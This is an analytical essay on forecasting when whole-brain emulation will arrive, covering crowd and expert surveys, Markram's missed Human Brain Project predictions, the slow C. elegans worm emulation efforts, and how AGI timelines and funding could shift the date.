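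The forecasters gave whole-brain emulation a higher chance of arriving in the next few decades than the neuroscientists did, but a lower chance of arriving by 2200. The median neuroscientist gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2075, while the forecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving more than three decades before then. But the median neuroscientist was 90% confident that it would arrive by 2200, and the forecasters gave more than a 25% chance that it would not. Comparing only the medians, 2073 for the forecasters and 2125 for the neuroscientists, makes the forecasters look more optimistic throughout.

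The 434 people who answered Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) gave emulation a 1% chance of reaching human-level digital intelligence before other kinds of AI.

Forecasting crowds can be good at predicting elections or inflation, partly because forecasters find out within months how they did. Forecasters of whole-brain emulation get hardly any such feedback. The clearest example is Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, where 41 people have estimated what an hour of an emulation's subjective time will cost. In June 2026 the median was $5,306, and the middle half of the probability ran from about $90 to $236,000, a roughly 2,600-fold range.

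An older copy of the same question, Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* (2019), shows a median of $7,223, also from 41 forecasters. Forecasting closes at the end of 2036, and the answer is due on 31 December 2300. Unless an emulation settles the question sooner, none of the forecasters will learn whether $5,306 or $7,223 was the better estimate.

With no result to learn from, the 41 forecasters can't improve their next estimate, and their median only sums up opinions, possibly well-informed ones.

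The worm questions will get answers sooner, but their forecasts already appear inconsistent. In October 2025, 115 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will C. elegans be uploaded* (2020) gave a 33% chance of an upload that satisfies top computational neuroscientists. At the same time, ten forecasters on Metaculus' *When will a digital model of the C. elegans nervous system* gave only a 25% chance that a model would reproduce the worm's full range of behaviour with at least 90% accuracy before 2044, and their median date was 2059. By August 2026, the second question had 14 forecasters and a median of 2050.

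Perhaps an emulated worm could satisfy top neuroscientists while failing to reproduce a tenth or more of the worm's behaviour. It seems at least as likely that two small groups answered similar questions without checking each other's forecasts. A median that moved nine years in ten months, as the number of forecasters rose by four, is a weak basis for planning.

### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, ran the Blue Brain project, which simulated a small column of rat cortex. In 2008 he told the journalist Jonah Lehrer that the column worked and only needed scaling up. "In ten years, this computer will be talking to us," he said (Lehrer 2008, *Out of the Blue*).

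Markram made the famous version of this prediction in a TED talk in Oxford in July 2009. *In Silico* (Hutton, 2024), a documentary about his project, includes the end of the talk. Markram said he hoped the audience was partly convinced that building a brain was not impossible, and added, "we can do it within 10 years." He said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED in ten years to talk to the audience.

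In 2013 the European Commission chose Henry Markram's Human Brain Project for one of two enormous grants, and he was still saying that a simulation of the human brain would take a decade. His predicted date had moved from 2018 to 2019 and then to 2023, each time ten years after he made the prediction.

The project ended in September 2023 without producing the hologram or simulating a human brain, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. It had received €607 million of a promised €1 billion and employed around 500 scientists. In 2014 Markram and two other executives cut much of the research on cognition, 18 laboratories left, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The board abolished the three-person executive committee the next year.

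The project did not produce a simulated human brain, so a forecast of one counts as a miss, though the project's other work may have been worth the money. Its researchers built an atlas covering some 200 brain regions, and a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons, or one for every 17,000 in a human brain. They also began a trial with 356 epilepsy patients to see whether computer models of their brains could guide surgery. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes an outside panel's favourable verdict, though EBRAINS inherited the project's tools.

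Markram disputed what he had forecast. Ten years to the day after the talk, Yong (2019) reported in *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* that Markram said he had never meant the simulation to do very much, and that it was to be a test bed where scientists could try out ideas without experimenting on animals. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Yong that this was circular, because researchers would already need very advanced ideas about the brain to build the simulation. Markram's explanation is also hard to reconcile with his forecast of a hologram that would give talks.

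At its loosest, "simulate a human brain" means running as many neurons as a brain has. The Fudan group did that in 2024 with guessed wiring, so by that standard Markram's prediction was off by about five years. In 2008 Markram himself took it to mean that the computer would talk, which has not happened yet.

Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved, doubted that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". A date in a funding pitch is partly meant to attract money, so missing it shows less about forecasting than a missed date from someone who wasn't seeking funding. The failure is still a reason to discount dates from people who are raising money, including several of those now giving dates for emulating a mouse brain.

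Many scientists expected the prediction to fail. When the grant was announced, National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* described many neuroscientists as in an uproar at the idea.

The forecast by Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, is harder to score because its final deadline is more than a decade away. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected the technology for scanning a brain from the inside with microscopic robots by the late 2020s and the remaining requirements for uploading in the early 2030s. He called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for success. As of December 2026, nobody has scanned even a mouse's brain with such robots. Missing the robot deadline wouldn't rule out uploading by the end of the 2030s, since other people plan to slice the brain instead, but it would remove the reason Kurzweil gave for that date.

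### Forty years of worm models

John White and his colleagues published the wiring of *C. elegans* in 1986, piecing it together from five worms. By 1991 Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös had modeled how the worm crawls. Two teams planned complete simulations in the late 1990s, but neither finished. A group at Hiroshima University got further in 2004 with a virtual worm that backed away when poked on the head. But according to the magazine Asterisk, the group didn't know the electrical properties of the connections, so it used a program to search for values that made the worm react correctly.

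In *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011), the programmer Jeff Kaufman reviewed attempts to simulate a nematode worm and expected a simulation in about ten years. Two new projects had encouraged him. OpenWorm was an open collaboration to model the whole animal, and Nemaload was a plan by David Dalrymple, then at MIT, to use light to stimulate neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the other neurons responded.

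Dalrymple expected to finish his worm emulation in two to three years, and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He also described himself as a disciple of Kurzweil, and so prone to ridiculously early dates. When another LessWrong user asked for numbers, Dalrymple gave a 76% chance of a complete functional simulation by June 2014 and 99.8% by the start of 2020. Someone else objected that PhD students are always wildly optimistic in their first years, and gave a 90% chance that there would be no worm emulation by 2015.

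The Brier score can measure the accuracy of forecasts like these. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast of a worm simulation | Probability given | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple, by June 2014 | 76% | 0.58 |
| Dalrymple, by January 2020 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| The sceptic, by 2015 | 10% | 0.01 |
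| Anyone who answered 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The sceptic, using a rule of thumb about students, made a better forecast than Dalrymple, who knew the project in detail. Dalrymple agreed that his figures probably reflected the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, and remarked that being aware of it doesn't make it go away.

He left the project in 2012. In 2015 Stephen Larson of OpenWorm told CNN that the group was "only 20 to 30 percent" of the way there (quoted in the LessWrong review *Whole brain emulation no progress on C elgans after 10 years*). Journalists had wrongly announced in late 2014 that scientists had uploaded a worm into a small robot, more than eleven years before the similar claim about a fly. Kaufman (2014), in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, replied that the simulated worms couldn't learn because their connection strengths were fixed,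 and that nobody had read the connection strengths from any individual worm.

### Why 302 neurons are so hard

Kenneth Hayworth told Kaufman that for many synapses on the worm's map in 2011, researchers didn't even know whether a signal would excite or inhibit the receiving neuron. The direct way to find out was patch clamping, which means placing an electrode on each cell by hand. With effort, someone can do this for about three neurons at once.

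Optical recording took over later. Calcium flows into a neuron when it is active, and engineered proteins can make the calcium glow. Bright, sensitive versions of these proteins arrived between 2013 and 2015, along with microscopes that light up a whole slice of the animal at once instead of scanning it point by point. Nemaload and the early OpenWorm began just before the tools they needed became available. Asterisk said in 2025 that researchers can now watch neurons throughout the worm's brain in real time. The equipment may allow this, but actual recordings still reached only about half of the neurons.

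If two neurons always become active together, one may be driving the other or a third may be driving both, and observation alone isn't enough to tell which. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023) therefore calls for experimenters to stimulate each neuron, and combinations of neurons, while observing all the rest. With 302 neurons, there are 45,451 possible pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three. No one would try them all, so experimenters need a good method for choosing which to stimulate next.

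Andrew Leifer's group has done much of the simplest version, stimulating one neuron at a time and watching others in the worm's head. An early version of the group's atlas covered 10,438 pairs of neurons, about 11% of the ordered pairs in the worm. The neurons' influence on each other differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because some signals travel outside the synapses. This is the best evidence so far that the 1986 wiring map is not enough by itself.

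Pooling data from many worms also causes problems. Suppose a neuron works with a lot of channel A and a little of channel B, or the reverse, but fails with a medium amount of both. A modeller who averages two healthy neurons of opposite kinds gets a model neuron that doesn't work. *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) therefore calls for several kinds of experiment on the same animal, repeated across many animals. The essay, published in The Transmitter, argues that the tools for mapping and controlling neurons already operate at the scale of the worm's whole nervous system.

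### Hard, or merely neglected?

Dalrymple later gave a different explanation for the delay. He wrote that he had been overconfident about how easy the work would be, and even more overconfident that other people would continue it. The project needed about $1 million and raised roughly a tenth of that. From 2014 to 2017, hardly anyone worked on uploading a worm. He guessed that one or two undergraduates on summer internships made up 3–8% of the world's effort.

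He blamed the incentives of academic careers for this. Uploading a worm requires advances in genetics, optics, computer vision and several other fields at once, and a partial upload makes a weak paper. Researchers also can't easily claim that the work is curing Alzheimer's disease.

One of the commenters on the LessWrong review drew the optimistic conclusion with an analogy. An airliner first landed itself in 1964, but SpaceX didn't land a rocket on its tail after a launch until 2015. A poorly funded laboratory that failed to do it in the 1970s would have been no reason to expect a wait of centuries. (Another commenter pointed out that a test vehicle called the DC-X had landed on its tail in 1993, on a budget of $60 million, which if anything helps the argument.)

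The pessimistic conclusion had come from Kaufman. In 2011 people had been working on worm simulations for about 15 years, and he expected them to need another 10. He guessed that a human would take 100 times as much discovery, and that success with worms would attract 10 times the effort:

years to a human emulation = (15 + 10) × 100 ÷ 10 = 250.

He concluded that nobody would upload a person this century. The worm upload still isn't finished, so the 25 years have become at least 30 and the 250 at least 300. But the answer depends almost entirely on the factor of 100. If a human takes only 10 times as much discovery as a worm, the 250 years becomes 25. A reader at the time found it strange that "no worm yet, but maybe in ten years" should delay human uploads by centuries.

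Researchers disagree about whether the worm is the easiest place to start. Hayworth thought well-studied mammalian tissue, such as the retina, would be easier to emulate because researchers understood its cells better. Larson disagreed because every cell in the worm has a name and its genes are far easier to manipulate. If Hayworth was right, the worm's forty-year record is weaker evidence about mammals than it seems.

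Neglect is a convincing explanation of what happened, but it doesn't excuse the forecasts. Anyone who gives a date for an emulation is predicting what people will fund and work on, as well as what is physically possible. The lack of funding is a defence of the science, but the 99.8% forecast was still wrong, and whoever funds a mouse emulation could also lose interest.

### When expert judgement is reliable

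Forecasts of AI have a longer record. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like amateurs', and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular suspicion that people place the date just before their own deaths.

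The 2024 survey doesn't fit this pattern, because its median of 2125 is a century away. Very few respondents can have hoped to be uploaded themselves, so wishful thinking is a less likely source of error, though that doesn't make them any better informed.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the subject has stable regularities and the expert has had long practice with prompt feedback. James Shanteau had earlier compared professions and found that livestock judges, chess masters and weather forecasters tend to perform well, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists tend to do badly. The first group's tasks repeat, have results that others can check, and can often be broken into parts.

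Predicting when the first upload will happen meets almost none of these conditions. No upload has ever happened, so nobody has had practice at predicting one, and the experts don't agree on which facts about the brain matter. The task partly meets only the last condition. Someone who manages a team of proofreaders has predicted hundreds of times how long a neuron will take to proofread, and has found out within days whether the prediction was right. That experience is a good reason to trust the person's judgement about proofreading, but it doesn't make their date for an upload much more trustworthy than anyone else's.

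A better survey of neuroscientists could include more near-term milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks a survey that asked AI experts about 32 milestones, many only a few years ahead, so readers could begin grading the forecasts while the experts were still working. The neuroscientists were asked about only three milestones, and the earliest year in their median answers is 2035. They gave worm emulation only a 10% chance by then, so its absence would be very weak evidence against their forecast.

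### Refusing, or widening the range

Nobody has emulated a human brain, so every predicted date that has already passed was too early. Even an excellent group of forecasters would have missed some dates this way. If 100 people named years spread realistically around 2073, a few of those years would fall before 2026. The long list of missed dates is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than it appears. The confidence attached to some of them, such as Dalrymple's 99.8%, is better evidence.

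Pessimistic forecasts, meanwhile, are still too early to judge. Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense* recalls that in 1998 the Nobel laureate Torsten Wiesel said understanding the brain would take "at least a century, maybe even a millennium". That forecast runs to at least 2098 and can be proved wrong only if researchers understand the brain before then.

The record does count against refusing to give any odds on short-range forecasts. In 2009 a person could have bet heavily against a talking simulation by 2019, for reasons many neuroscientists were giving openly, and been right. The user who put 90% on "no worm by 2015" was also right. Someone with total Knightian uncertainty would have had to treat Markram's deadline and the sceptics' doubts as equally unfounded, when the doubts were better founded.

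The case for refusing to give odds is stronger for 2075 or 2125, because nobody has shown any skill at forecasting that far ahead. That lack of skill calls for a wider range of dates, and the worm forecasts give a rough idea of how much wider. Kaufman predicted a wait of ten years for a worm emulation, and Dalrymple predicted two or three. Both waits have already reached fifteen years, so they are at least 1.5 and 5 times as long as predicted. If the wait for Schons's late 2040s stretched by even the smaller factor, a human emulation would arrive around 2060. Two forecasts about one animal are a tiny sample, and both factors will keep growing until somebody emulates the worm.

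Another check uses only the time a problem has been open. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that if something has lasted *T* years and there is nothing special about the moment when you look, then

chance that it ends within another *t* years = *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*).

In October 2025 the worm's wiring had been available for 39 years, so the rule gave about a 10% chance of an emulation by 2030, while the Metaculus crowd gave 33%. When the neuroscientists answered their survey, the rule gave about a 35% chance by 2045, and they gave 50%. Both groups can defend their higher forecasts because the rule takes no account of the recording tools that arrived after 2013. But their optimism depends on that defence, so someone who doubts the tools should stay closer to the rule.

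The two crowds' forecasts give different values for the earlier option, which costs 1, pays 10 if uploads arrive by 2075, and so breaks even at a 10% chance. If a human emulation would count as an upload, the median neuroscientist's answer is exactly 10% by that year, so the expected gain is zero. The Metaculus median falls in 2073, which makes the chance slightly over 50% and the expected gain about 4. Someone who trusts both crowds equally should buy the option, but someone who thinks even the neuroscientists were too optimistic, as Gott's rule suggests they were about the worm, should decline.

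## How advanced AI and funding could move the date

Neither the neuroscientists nor the Metaculus forecasters had to state their assumptions about AI. Two people who agree about the brain could still give dates fifty years apart if one expects AI to take over most scientific work in the 2030s and the other expects that in the 2080s.

In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, djbinder examines how the date of emulation depends on the date of AGI. djbinder mostly rejects the idea that emulated people could make the arrival of AGI safer, because they would come too late and cost too much, and advises against investing in emulation. But emulation could still come as little as a year or two after AGI. If AGI arrived in 2032, a human emulation might follow by 2034, well before Schons's late 2040s.

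### Emulation or AI first?

djbinder thinks human emulation is decades away without AGI, and the earliest date experts give is the mid-2040s. AGI should come within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. The gap between AGI and emulation is wider for uploads, because Schons's date seems to refer to a generic brain whose synapses never change.

The memo says basically everyone who has thought about it expects AI to arrive before emulation, but Robin Hanson is an exception. In *When will computers be smarter than humans*, written when GPT-3 was still making news, he put his median estimate for human-level AI at about 2150 and guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" to get there first than AI based on language models. In 2024 he still expected emulations to arrive before other cheap AGI, according to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI*.

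In 1983, impressive AI demonstrations persuaded Hanson to leave physics for AI research. He later concluded that similar demonstrations had appeared every decade since 1950. In his blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he estimated that at past rates of progress, ordinary AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield, while emulation looked about a century away.

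Those past rates no longer hold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made their coding four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. One reader commented under Hanson's post that it had "aged badly", which seems right about the order of arrival.

AISafety.info gives another reason to expect AGI first. Anyone who understands the brain's parts well enough to copy them could probably build a brain-like AI sooner, just as someone with a half-working mechanical bird could have built a fixed-wing aeroplane. djbinder doubts that neuroscience helps AI much, and estimates that $100 million spent on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. This disagreement doesn't change the expected order, because AI is advancing quickly without copying brains.

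### From AGI to a human emulation

The memo's timetable assumes that AI takes over everything people now do by thinking or computing. Experts spent 3.5 hours per neuron proofreading one cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. AI would do it for the cost of the computing. Chemistry, imaging and animal tests would still take time, and they mostly have to happen in order.

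Researchers would first work out the rules for how neurons respond and change. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature. If molecular simulations can replace most of the experiments, two batches of neurons might be enough, one to derive the rules and one to check them. Otherwise, researchers would need three or four batches, which could cost about as much as the scan.

Next they would scan at least one mouse, run the emulation and compare its behaviour with that of living mice. If the behaviour didn't match, each new attempt would take weeks or months. It would make sense to scan a person only after the mouse emulation worked, because a person's brain can be sliced only once.

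| Stage | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules | 3 months | 12 months |
| Testing on mice | 2 months | 4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2 months | 4 months |
| Total | 7 months | 20 months |

djbinder rounds the shortest total down to six months, assumes about $10 billion of spending on equipment, and thinks more than a year is more realistic. The memo's summary is more cautious and speaks of several years.

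Several years seems a better estimate. The timetable starts when a superintelligent AI has removed every obstacle except the physical ones, and the first AGI may not be that capable. The mouse tests may also be too short to catch the slow drift that small errors in the rules could cause. Even at five times natural speed, roughly the fastest in the memo's forecast for a human emulation, a year of simulated life takes about ten weeks to run. A careful team might also want to repeat the tests with monkeys.

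### Sixteen thousand microscopes

The memo's best-known number is an estimate that scanning a human brain in one year would take 16,000 microscopes. The most advanced version of expansion microscopy images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours, so one microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres. A human brain has 1.2 million, which comes to some 900,000 microscopes. Another kind of microscope collects data 56 times as fast, but not yet finely enough to trace neurons. If engineers could combine the two,

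900,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 16,000.

Nobody has demonstrated the combined instrument. Parts for 16,000 of them would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, and preparing the tissue would take 1,000 to 2,000 people. Manufacturers make only a few hundred research microscopes of these general types a year. djbinder regards building enough instruments as a modest industrial job, limited mainly by the supply of components.

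But the timetable allows two to four months for the human scan, not a year. Finishing in three months would take 64,000 microscopes and $4–8 billion of parts, which probably accounts for most of the $10 billion. The builders would also have to order the microscopes before the mouse tests showed whether these recorded the right things. Waiting for the results would lengthen the schedule by the time it takes to build the microscopes.

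The stains are another risk. One imaging pass can show four to six kinds of molecule, and repeated staining can raise that to about 20. Schons has warned that an accurate model might need hundreds. At five per pass, even 100 kinds would take the same 16,000 microscopes 20 passes, or 20 years, if the tissue survived that much washing.

A superintelligence might find a better method. In the memo, djbinder doubts this because the scan has to extract petabytes of personal detail from features about 15 nanometres across, and no known signal could carry that much data out of a living head without damaging it. But djbinder admits to not having tried very hard to think of alternatives, so the timetable could be too long as well as too short.

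### Schons's doubt about AI

Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps. AI can't speed up a chemical reaction, some of the skill belongs to people who have spent years in the lab, and ethical questions slow work on human brain tissue.

A simple formula shows what is at issue:

time with AI = physical time + (thinking time ÷ speed-up).

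Schons's date, the late 2040s, is about 22 years away. If, for illustration, half of that time goes on physical work with chemistry, animals and equipment, and AI makes the other half ten times faster, the total falls to about 12 years. No AI could get it below 11, however fast it was. The memo's longest total, 20 months, could be right only if physical work made up less than 8% of the 22 years.

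Money can shorten physical work too. Sixty microscopes finish in a month what five finish in a year, and much of the 22 years may be spent waiting for grants and earlier results. But if 24 steps in a row each have a 90% chance of working the first time, the chance that they all do is 8%. Schons's doubt is therefore a strong objection to a six-month timeline but a much weaker one to a five-year timeline. djbinder basically agrees with him about the period before AGI, so they may disagree only about what happens afterwards, which Schons does not discuss.

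### Would anyone still want one?

Once AGI exists, emulations may be poor value for money. djbinder estimates that running one person at normal speed would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, mainly because the chips have to hold several petabytes of synapse data in memory. Renting them would cost $40,000 an hour. Even at five times normal speed, an hour of the person's work would cost $8,000, compared with $200 for a senior professional. The Metaculus median is similar, at $5,306. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper chips wouldn't make emulations more competitive with AI, because they would make AI cheaper too.

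The economy of emulated workers that the LessWrong user wanted to model in 2015 would then never exist, even if emulation worked perfectly. But emulation could have customers besides employers. Someone who hopes to survive death through an upload won't accept a chatbot instead, and Schons mostly wants brain models for studying the brain and its diseases.

Economic growth might also make the cost trivial. Hanson expects that with human-level AI the world economy could double every few months. After ten doublings, $10 billion would be about as small a share of the economy as $10 million is today, and a hobbyist might pay for an emulation. In other futures, governments ban emulation or AI leaves nobody able to want it. Estimating the chance that anyone builds an emulation therefore depends mostly on judging what kind of world follows AGI, and neuroscientists have no special knowledge of that.

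### An example with three AGI dates

All the numbers in this table are invented. The delays get shorter because later AGI would find better microscopes and more brain data waiting.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Delay | Emulation possible | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 40% | 6 years | 2036 | 60% | 24% |
| 2040 | 35% | 4 years | 2044 | 60% | 21% |
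| 2070 | 25% | 2 years | 2072 | 60% | 15% |

The chance of an emulation is 24% by 2036, 45% by 2044 and 60% by 2072, which leaves a 40% chance that one is never built. The median year is 2072, or 2044 if we count only the futures in which somebody builds one. If the chance of ever building one falls from 60% to 45%, with nothing about brains or AI changed, there is no median year because the total never reaches 50%.

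Cutting every delay to one year would bring the dates forward by one to five years, while the AGI dates span forty years. So almost all of the spread in this forecast comes from the AGI dates. The table assumes that emulation is feasible and leaves out emulation before AGI, which would be quite likely in the last row if Schons's dates are right.

A forecast like this can also move a long way without any news about brains. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Anyone who had tied an upload date to his forecast would have had to bring that date forward by more than a year.

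### How uncertain the AI dates are

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should have a narrow range of dates for advanced AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045. To be confident in either date, you have to assume that many equally well-informed people see the matter less clearly than you do.

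Many forecasters are also unsure of their own dates. Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, has a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work, but his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. In July he still thought it was probably a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

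Adding the two years in the memo's timetable to Ord's AI dates gives a median of about 2040 for when human emulation becomes possible, with a range from about 2031 to 2128. The Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance of emulation before January 2042. Ord's dates imply roughly the same chance if there is an even chance that emulation is both feasible and built promptly.

The neuroscientists' estimate of 10% by 2075 is harder to reconcile with Ord's forecast for AI. His range implies a chance of transformative AI by 2073 somewhere between 50% and 90%, so 10% would mean that emulation has only an 11–20% chance of being feasible and built soon after transformative AI arrives. Some of the neuroscientists may believe that, but others may not have considered AGI when they answered questions about memory and brains.

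Ord admits that "no idea when it will happen" describes such a wide range better than "4 years" does. But unlike the LessWrong commenter, who refused to give odds, he still uses them. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. Since a book takes about five years to have an effect, he concludes that writing one keeps about 80% of its expected value, which he could not have calculated without odds. Ord also warns officials against using the uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever date they like or to wait for it to go away.

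### What one funder could change

Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation, and djbinder estimates their funding at the low tens of millions of dollars a year. A billion dollars would be 10 to 50 times that. Even the $100 million that Schons wants for a fly or fish emulation equals several years of the field's budget, so one rich donor could decide whether that work starts soon or is delayed another decade.

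djbinder thinks money spent before AGI would achieve little. Laboratories take years to hire and train people, so if AGI arrives within five years, a large donation would have basically no useful effect. In the memo's rough model, $100 million shortens the timetable after AGI by about nine days. Even 20 years of preparation and $3 billion from the whole field would save only three months.

Those figures include only time saved after AGI. If AGI takes until 2070, it can't help for over forty years, and the same $100 million might pay for the small-animal emulation that Schons's whole sequence depends on. Two donors can therefore accept all of the memo's arithmetic and still disagree about whether to give, because one expects AGI in 2030 and the other in 2070.

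Dalrymple, known online as davidad, once planned to emulate a worm. He has since proposed an uploading "moonshot", the subject of the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work*. AISafety.info describes it as a concrete plan for emulation by 2040. That date is plausible only if somebody is likely to fund the plan and carry it out.

### Forecasting other people's choices

Predicting whether a particular billionaire will pay for a mouse emulation looks a lot like Knight's example of a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory, because there are no similar cases from which to calculate the odds. The forecast can also affect the decision. If donors follow the memo's advice not to fund emulation before AGI, they make its prediction that emulation will come after AGI more likely to come true.

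Conditional forecasts avoid part of this problem. "If a superintelligent AI exists in 2035 and someone immediately spends $10 billion, there is a 50% chance of a human emulation by 2040" is a claim about chemistry, microscopes and brains that specialists can debate. Funders also need conditional forecasts to compare the expected date with and without their money. Estimating the probability that they will donate doesn't help them, because that is the decision they are making.

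But nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never comes true. And people who can't influence the decision, such as an investor or an economist building a model, still have to guess what others will do, though they can use a range. In the invented example, suppose the chance that someone builds an emulation if it is feasible is between 30% and 90%. The chance of one by 2075 is then between 30% and 90% of the chance that emulation is feasible. The option that costs 1 and pays 10 breaks even at 10%, so a buyer should buy if they put feasibility above a third and decline if they put it below 11%, whatever they think funders will do. A buyer whose estimate falls between those figures needs to forecast the funders' behavior too.
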